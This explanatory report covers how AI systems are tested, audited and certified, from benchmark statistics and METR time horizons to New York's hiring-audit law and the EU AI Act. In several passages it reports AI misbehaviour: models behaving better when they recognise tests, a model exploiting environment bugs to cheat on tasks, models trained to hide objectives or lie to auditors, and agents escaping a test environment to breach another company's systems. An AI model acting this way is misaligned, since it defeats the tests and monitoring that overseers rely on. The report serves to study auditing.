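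If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean run may overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose it passes all 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them. Only the other 100 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3%. The auditor doesn't know which tests the model didn't recognise, or whether there were any.

### NIST on benchmark statistics

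Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks. In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide to running them, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST states that such evaluations can't meet every objective, though they help when time, expertise or money is short. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges the agency to make reliability an objective too, because accuracy alone isn't enough. NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the guide by early December.

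A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's *New Report*, published in February, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. An auditor needs generalized accuracy to draw conclusions about a model in use. Its confidence interval is wider because a different set of questions would have given a different score. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

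Suppose a model answers 83% of 200 questions correctly. Asking each question ten times may make this estimate more precise, depending on whether the model fails the same questions each time. If it always gets the same 34 wrong, the 95% interval for generalized accuracy stays at about 5 percentage points either way. If it has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, the 2,000 answers narrow the interval to about 1.6 points either way.

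NIST found differences of this kind when it tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. The models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of logic questions, but they were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on the word problems. NIST measured this with generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model together. The method can give narrower intervals than a simple average, but it needs more assumptions.

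On a benchmark of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. This should worry anyone who picks test questions by intuition, because passing the "expert" questions is weak evidence that a model will correctly answer the ones people find easier.

Generalized accuracy still covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and the official guidance goes little further. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, excludes red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. Auditors need the most help with interpretation, because they have to draw a conclusion from the results.

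In August, NIST published a draft method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives, according to ANSI (2026). It also started a programme in July that tests models on data they can't have seen in advance, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains. This stops a model from scoring well by memorising the answers, but it doesn't make the questions resemble the work a model would do in a hospital.

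### When the tests run out

An auditor may have to judge whether a model is unable to do something, such as carry out a cyberattack without help. Easy tests are no use for this, because a model that passes all of them may still be able to do much harder tasks.

METR has had this problem when measuring a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that by April the interval for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few sufficiently hard tasks.

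METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, which METR calls cheating. When METR counted those attempts as failures, the estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

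METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). At that pace, tasks that are hard enough today may be too easy within a year. Tasks without checkable answers need human judges. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are informative, but other judges might have scored the work differently.

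Trends seem less affected by these problems than single figures are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An auditor could reasonably rely on METR's data to say that models are improving fast, but should be much more careful about certifying that one model stays below a given level.

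### What auditors can detect with more access

An auditor who suspects that test scores are misleading might want to look inside the model. Black-box access only lets auditors send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its intermediate calculations. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access, because white-box access allows stronger attacks and closer study of how the model reaches its answers. Documents, code and training data also help auditors decide what to look for.

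In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and had teams with different levels of access search for it. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. This suggests that greater access helps, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The teams may also have differed in skill.

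In a more carefully controlled study, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. On a fairness task, in which the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, access to the model's internals cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was large enough. The outputs already contain the information needed to estimate the gap, so an auditor could compare a lender's approval rates for two groups without seeing inside the model.

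On another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by the probability that the auditor rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. When the auditor saw only the outputs, it scored about 0.50 no matter how many queries it made. The score rose by 0.08 when the auditor could see the model's raw numerical score before it was rounded to yes or no, and by roughly another 0.11 when the auditor could see all the internal layers.

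The last task was to catch lies by four language models that had sometimes been told to lie about simple facts. Auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. These scores are for the kind of lie the auditors had trained on. On new kinds of lie, auditors with full access and all the data averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. More access sometimes made the result worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned details specific to the familiar kind.

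In practice, outsiders may get much less than this. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. METR also thinks some questions can't be settled by an ordinary test before release. It says an auditor needs deep access to a company's internal systems to check that models aren't just getting better at avoiding the company's monitoring.

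### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can measure an auditor's detection rate by hiding known faults and counting how many the auditor finds. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One correct guess counted as a success.

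| Tools the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that set up simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
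| Chat, plus adjusting the target's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals, which seems to contradict the 2025 exercise. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but did not help on the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored good evidence a tool had produced, or couldn't tell it from noise. So access may be more useful to an auditor who knows how to use it. Success averaged only 22.2% on the hardest kind of model.

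These rates may understate what auditors can do now, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. But allowing ten guesses is generous. Every model also had something to find, so AuditBench can't show how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, included both sound and flawed models. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients. In others, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary value, such as a certain blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, with access only to its predictions.

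It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so Liu and Yang treated them as 24 independent results, which gives a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. Treating all 72 as independent would have raised the lower end to 88%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

The same auditor also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them, and 60% failed the check they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, and 15% of all 1,089 described something that could not be found in the model in a later check. The auditor reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on sound models, so a hospital that rejected every model with a reported problem would have rejected nearly all the sound ones. However, the planted flaw was listed first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, so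 a person checking from the top would usually have found it quickly.

The 96% doesn't apply to language models. A stroke model has 25 inputs and returns one number, so an auditor can explore it systematically. Liu and Yang also planted large flaws and named the three general kinds of problem in their instructions. A simple script written to look for those kinds found all 24. Neither study measures how well an auditor finds a fault nobody has thought to describe.

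### The testers' reply

Testers can accept these limits and still argue that they apply mostly to a single round of tests before release. Continuous monitoring covers many more cases than laboratory tests, and those cases come from real use. A group of hospitals that drafts 10,000 reports a day with the same version of a model will produce three million in 300 days.

The drawback is that patients bear any failures that occur while the hospitals are counting. A vendor can limit this harm by expanding in stages. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the hospitals should expect at most about 3*k* failures in the next *k* × *n* uses. If the vendor doubles the total each time, *k* is 1 and each stage risks up to about three failures. If each stage is ten times as large as everything before it, that rises to about 30. Staged expansion works well for leaks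 that staff notice and can contain, but not for failures that would be disastrous the first time. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and open problems in monitoring, drawn from workshops and published research.

Testers also rarely rely on tests alone. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it combined capability tests with an automated review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR decide that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and the answers made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. An assurance case can set out how these kinds of evidence together support a conclusion.

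Other evidence can reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. Suppose the design of the report-drafting system gives an auditor 90% confidence that it leaks data less than once in a million reports. The auditor assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the system is broken and leaks once in 1,000 reports. After 5,000 clean tests, the probability that it is broken falls from 10% to below 0.1%, without anyone running three million tests. But if a broken system would leak once in 100,000 reports, the same 5,000 tests reduce the probability only from 10% to 9.6%. The conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about how often a broken system would leak, which the tests can't establish.

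Pooled evidence is also harder for outsiders to check than a count of failures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment in a way they would not with a result such as "no leaks in 1,000 reports".

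The testers' best answer is probably to make a weaker claim, since many uses don't require a failure rate as low as one in a million. The outside firm could sign a conclusion that, for letters like those sampled in October, version 3 of the report-drafting model leaks another patient's data in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 reports. Test results can support that conclusion if the firm has checked how the vendor chose the letters and judged the reports.

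If the hospital drafts 100,000 reports a year, that still allows 300 leaks. The hospital may want fewer, so it could add a simple filter that compares every name and date of birth in a draft with the patient's record. If testers plant 300 leaks and the filter catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of leaks. Together, the two results bring the limit down to about three leaks a year. That figure holds only if the planted leaks resemble real ones, because the filter won't catch a draft that describes another patient without giving a name or date of birth.

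## Can auditors be independent, and do they reach the same verdict?

A vendor that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can get quotes from several certifiers and pick whichever it likes. It then proposes the scope, pays the bill and decides three years later whether to rehire the same firm. ISO's impartiality rules bar the certifier from also selling the vendor advice, but they allow the rest of this arrangement. A certifier known for being strict could lose work to a more lenient one.

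A hospital reading the certificate can't tell whether this pressure affected the result, or whether another certifier would have reached the same verdict. Even two auditors with nothing to gain may read the same evidence differently. Much of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. For many, a private firm visits in three seasons of the year, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm.

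The rules already included safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

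- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

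Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors who charged 24,000 had probably skipped some measurements, which may explain the false reports.

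The new arrangement made false reports of compliance 80% less likely, a fall of 23 percentage points. Average pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut pollution the most.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm still reported more truthfully under the new rules. So Gujarat's main problem seems to have been the incentives rather than a shortage of people able to take honest readings.

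The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to skip it.

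A 20% chance of a repeat reading is a stronger deterrent than it may sound. If the engineers choose plants independently, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one checked.

Someone could check AI test results in a similar way, by running the same version of the X-ray model on a fresh set of scans. But the checker would have to allow for chance. If the model catches 92% of cancers, two honest tests on 200 scans each will differ by more than about five percentage points roughly one time in 20. Much of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would be harder to check, because instruments can't measure things like whether top management has shown leadership.

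The regulator in Gujarat punished serious violations and could order a plant's electricity cut off. Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. If nobody acts on an AI audit, making it more accurate may not make the AI any safer.

### What New York City requires of a hiring audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires yearly independent bias audits of some software that employers use to hire or promote people. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the world's first such law for commercial products. The employer must hire the auditor, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

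The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool scores candidates, the share that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest share of any group to get an "impact ratio". The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Black women, but not age or disability.

This is similar to the lender's fairness test described earlier, except that the lender's model had to reach a ratio of 0.8, while Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can comply by publishing that result, although it may still face action under other discrimination laws.

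### Employers that decide whether the law applies to them

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

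The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

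The city could define covered tools by what they do, so that an employer could not avoid an audit by describing its hiring process differently. Auditors are not to blame for this avoidance, and stricter rules on their independence would not affect an employer that never hires one.

The published audits may also be skewed towards favourable results. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A poor ratio could help someone suing for discrimination, so an employer's lawyers might consider a fine for not posting the smaller risk. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that figure.

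In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. That doesn't contradict the earlier count, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

### How auditors applied the same formula

Auditors calculate the impact ratio by dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should be an easy test of whether they agree. No ratio should be above 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

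Suppose a tool selects 240 of 600 white applicants (40%), 68 of 200 Black applicants (34%) and 5 of 10 Pacific Islander applicants (50%). The city's rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as the Pacific Islanders do here. If the auditor also excludes them as a comparison group, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.34 ÷ 0.40, or 0.85. If the auditor keeps them as the comparison group, it is 0.34 ÷ 0.50, or 0.68. Two auditors with the same counts could therefore report ratios on opposite sides of 0.8.

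Choosing the comparison group after seeing the results also lets chance affect the ratios. Suppose a tool gives every applicant a 40% chance of selection. In a group of ten, it has about a 17% chance of selecting six or more. If that group then becomes the comparison group, every group with a 40% selection rate gets a ratio of 0.67 or less, although the tool treats all groups alike.

Missing data caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If those 50 were all women, the ratio would be 0.60 if the tool rejected them all (45 of 150 women selected) and 1.27 if it selected them all (95 of 150).

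Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share was 28%. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but even the milder assumption leaves many of the published results in doubt.

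Some of the auditors' choices are harder to excuse. The rules allow an auditor to use "test data" when an employer has too few real results, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually give every large group a ratio near 1, whatever the tool does to real applicants. Another auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

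The city could have prevented some of this with clearer rules. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can also leave out results from certain periods if the summary discloses this. But no rule required anyone to announce a pass based on so little data.

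Automating the law's calculations would make them more consistent but would not improve the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their auditing firm built to do these calculations, but they still list data reliability among the problems lawmakers need to address.

### What auditors mean by independence

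In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about Local Law 144 and found that they did not agree on what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit. Others carried out the audit, advised on fixing the problems it found, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Several did more than one of these jobs.

The law defines an independent auditor as an outside expert with no financial stake in the product or the employer. Many of the auditors interviewed had audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some early audits were internal, on the argument that another department of the employer counted as independent. ISO would call these first-party audits.

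Two interviewees noted that US law bars the auditors of public companies from selling those clients certain other services. Others saw advice as part of a good audit. One said that working closely with clients had improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. This is a reasonable argument for giving advice, but it is a weak reason to let the adviser sign the audit. A company could hire one firm to repair its records and another to examine them, although a small employer might resent paying two firms.

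Auditors also had trouble getting evidence. Most employers rent their hiring software, and the law places no duty on the vendor that holds the data. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data, and that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because roughly half of the US population is.

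Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, and not every auditor with published work agreed to take part. The interviews do suggest that an auditor's independence from the employer is of limited use if the auditor gets all the data from the employer or its vendor.

Wider surveys of the field found similar gaps. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing and recommended that auditors be formally evaluated and perhaps accredited. Ojewale and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners, reviewed 390 audit tools, and found plenty of tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for discovering harms or holding anyone to account. Birhane, Steed and colleagues, in *AI auditing* (2024), called the field "muddled and imprecise". Since then, ISO has published its rules for AIMS certifiers and Singapore has begun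 accrediting testers, so some of these complaints are out of date.

### One problem or seventeen

A New York State Comptroller review, published in December 2025, provides a rare comparison of two examiners. It covered the enforcement of Local Law 144 by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department examined 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

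If each problem concerned a different audit, the two offices agreed on at most 16 of the 32. Neither office takes fees from the employers, so the conflict of interest seen in Gujarat can't explain the difference. According to the Comptroller, the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 problems are only potential violations, and closer review might clear some of them.

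The department depended on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% went to the wrong place. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department has agreed to most of the recommendations and plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI sells these audits, so it would benefit if employers took the advice.

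No published study appears to have compared the findings of two certification teams auditing the same company under ISO/IEC 42001. If one did, a high rate of agreement would not be enough to show that the auditors were reliable. If two auditors each marked 90% of the requirements as met, choosing at random, they would on average both mark "met" on 81% of the requirements and "not met" on 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time without having looked at any evidence.

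Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two auditors actually agreed on 90% of the requirements, κ would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A certifier could advertise the 90% agreement, but a hospital would learn more from κ, and more still from how often the auditors agreed on major nonconformities, which can block a certificate.

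### Certificates without a real examination

A certificate issued without a proper examination is a bigger worry than disagreement between honest auditors. In 2026, an online post made this accusation about Delve, a start-up that promised to use AI agents to get companies through compliance certification in days instead of months. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the post alleged that Delve had misled hundreds of clients and fabricated evidence of "board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened".

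Delve did not respond to Inc.'s request for comment, but it has said that its templates are starting points and that customers finalise their own materials. The allegations concern compliance work in general, including the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and Inc.'s account does not mention ISO/IEC 42001.

Even if the allegations are false, the business model raises a question for AI auditors, because software can now write a convincing risk assessment, meeting minutes and a year of review records in an afternoon. An auditor who mainly reads documents would find it hard to tell these from the records of a company that did the work. Interviews are some protection, because an employee who has never attended the monthly risk meeting will struggle to describe it. Original test logs are better, especially if the auditor can rerun part of the test.

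At least one claim of ISO/IEC 42001 certification has been doubtful. Sigman (2025) reports in *ISO 42001* that, before the final standard was published, an organisation claimed to be the first to hold a certificate. Sigman, a manager at the certification body Schellman, does not name the organisation and uses the case to argue for accredited certificates, which Schellman sells.

### Accreditation and witnessed audits

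Certifiers can reply that accreditation bodies supervise them. Sigman explains that before accrediting a certifier, the accreditation body reviews the certifier's methods and the competence of its teams. Assessors also watch the certifier's auditors at work with a client, which is called a witnessed audit. The accreditation body repeats this process every year.

Having an assessor watch an audit probably catches incompetent auditors fairly well, since the assessor will notice if the team doesn't know what training data are. It is less likely to catch lenient auditors, who can be strict when they know they are being watched and relaxed for the rest of the year. The engineers in Gujarat avoided this problem by repeating readings that the auditors had already taken. An accreditation body could copy that method by choosing finished audits at random and sending a second team to examine the same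 records.

Repeat checks need not take much auditor time. If each took half as long as a ten-day audit and covered one audit in five, they would add an average of one auditor day per certificate. They would also show how often two teams agree, which nobody has yet measured. The Gujarat results don't prove that repeat checks would work without the other three changes, but they would be easier to introduce than random assignment, which would stop companies from choosing their own certifier.

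### Rotation, registers and an oversight board

Rotation means making a company change its auditor after a set number of years, so the auditor has less to gain from pleasing the client. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of its audits contained false reports of compliance. The limit may have prevented something worse, but it wasn't enough, because an auditor who has to leave one plant still needs a reputation that will attract other clients. Rotation would also be difficult in countries with only a handful of accredited AIMS certifiers, and each new team would have to learn the client's systems from scratch.

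Under Local Law 144, each employer posts its own audit, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding them. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in a public register and keep the old ones.

Such a register would let anyone see if an auditor had never failed a client. That might mean the auditor is lenient or only that its clients are good, but a regulator would know which auditors to check first. The register would still omit audits that employers paid for and then withheld. To include those, the city could require auditors to register each job before they see any results, as researchers do with clinical trials.

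The most ambitious response to these problems is an oversight board for auditors. After 2002, the auditors of US public companies had to answer to a private non-profit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and can fine them. Groves and colleagues note that third-party auditing in other sectors relies on standards of practice and a body that judges malpractice, but AI auditing in New York City has neither. A board for AI could have settled which comparison group to use for the impact ratio and disciplined an auditor who tested a hiring tool on random numbers.

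Such a board does not change who pays the auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported mandatory auditor rotation in the 2002 reform, but Congress left it out, and companies continued to pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. An AI board could go further by collecting a fee from every company that seeks a certificate and assigning the auditor itself. Companies would object that a randomly chosen auditor might know nothing about medical imaging, so the board would have to choose from a list of qualified firms. For some kinds of AI, that list may still be very short.

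## What legal weight should a certificate or framework carry?

Suppose the X-ray model misses a patient's cancer on a scan from an old machine, and the vendor holds a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A court or regulator could ignore the certificate or treat it as some evidence that the vendor took care. It could also presume that the vendor obeyed the law until someone proves otherwise, or let the certificate defeat the claim.

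The European Union presumes legal compliance when a system meets certain standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them. Colorado and Texas passed laws that gave some legal credit for following a voluntary framework, but Colorado has since repealed its law.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider is a company that develops or commissions a system and sells or uses it under its own name. The Act applies to companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output there, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law.

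Many of the duties are general. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. The European Commission therefore asks standards bodies to write harmonised standards, which turn legal requirements into technical ones. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

The European Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Authorities must then presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission calls this the "presumption of conformity" in a reply published by the European Ombudsman. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

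The presumption of conformity covers only the duties that the standard covers. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, so a provider can see which duties those are. Providers may comply in some other way, but they must then demonstrate full compliance themselves. The presumption depends on following the standard, not on holding a certificate, so a certified vendor that stops following its procedures can no longer rely on the presumption.

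### EN 18286 and the quality management system

Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have a documented quality management system. It must include procedures for testing the AI system before, during and after development, managing data, monitoring the AI system after sale and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. It must also state who is accountable for each. The law firm CMS describes a draft European standard, EN 18286, as translating Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit.

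In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented the finished standard as the first to support the AI Act. The standard applies to providers in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission's decision citing EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

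A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore claim the presumption only for its quality management system, not for its model's accuracy, its data quality or human oversight. The Commission has requested separate standards on those subjects but does not appear to have cited any by early December. The X-ray vendor could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still have to show, with its own evidence, that missing 8% of cancers is an appropriate level of accuracy.

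### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not suffice

The Commission prefers to use international standards where it can, but it requested a new one because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. adamleonsmith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's AI Office had indicated by May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the Act.

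ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation's own aims and the risks to them, while the AI Act concerns the risks that a product poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Dhiman observes that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets the vendor set its own risk criteria. In the case of the old scanners, the vendor might therefore decide that retraining costs too much, accept the remaining risk and keep its certificate. But Article 9 of the Act requires the vendor to eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible, so cost is a much weaker excuse if retraining would work.

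An AIMS may cover only one division, but the Act's duties apply to every high-risk system the company provides. The Act also sets some requirements that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open, such as deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Much of the work is still useful for both the standard and the Act, because a vendor can use the same good test records and complaint files for each.

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026. The endorsement notice in the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) records that CEN and CENELEC approved the text "without any modification". Their members had to make it a national standard by September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. A vendor can now truthfully say that its AI management system meets a European standard, which could easily mislead a buyer.

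The European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 did not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The contents list of the European edition has no annex matching its clauses to the Act, and the Commission has not cited the edition for that purpose. A certificate to EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 therefore has the same weight under the Act as one to the 2023 text.

### When a provider may assess itself

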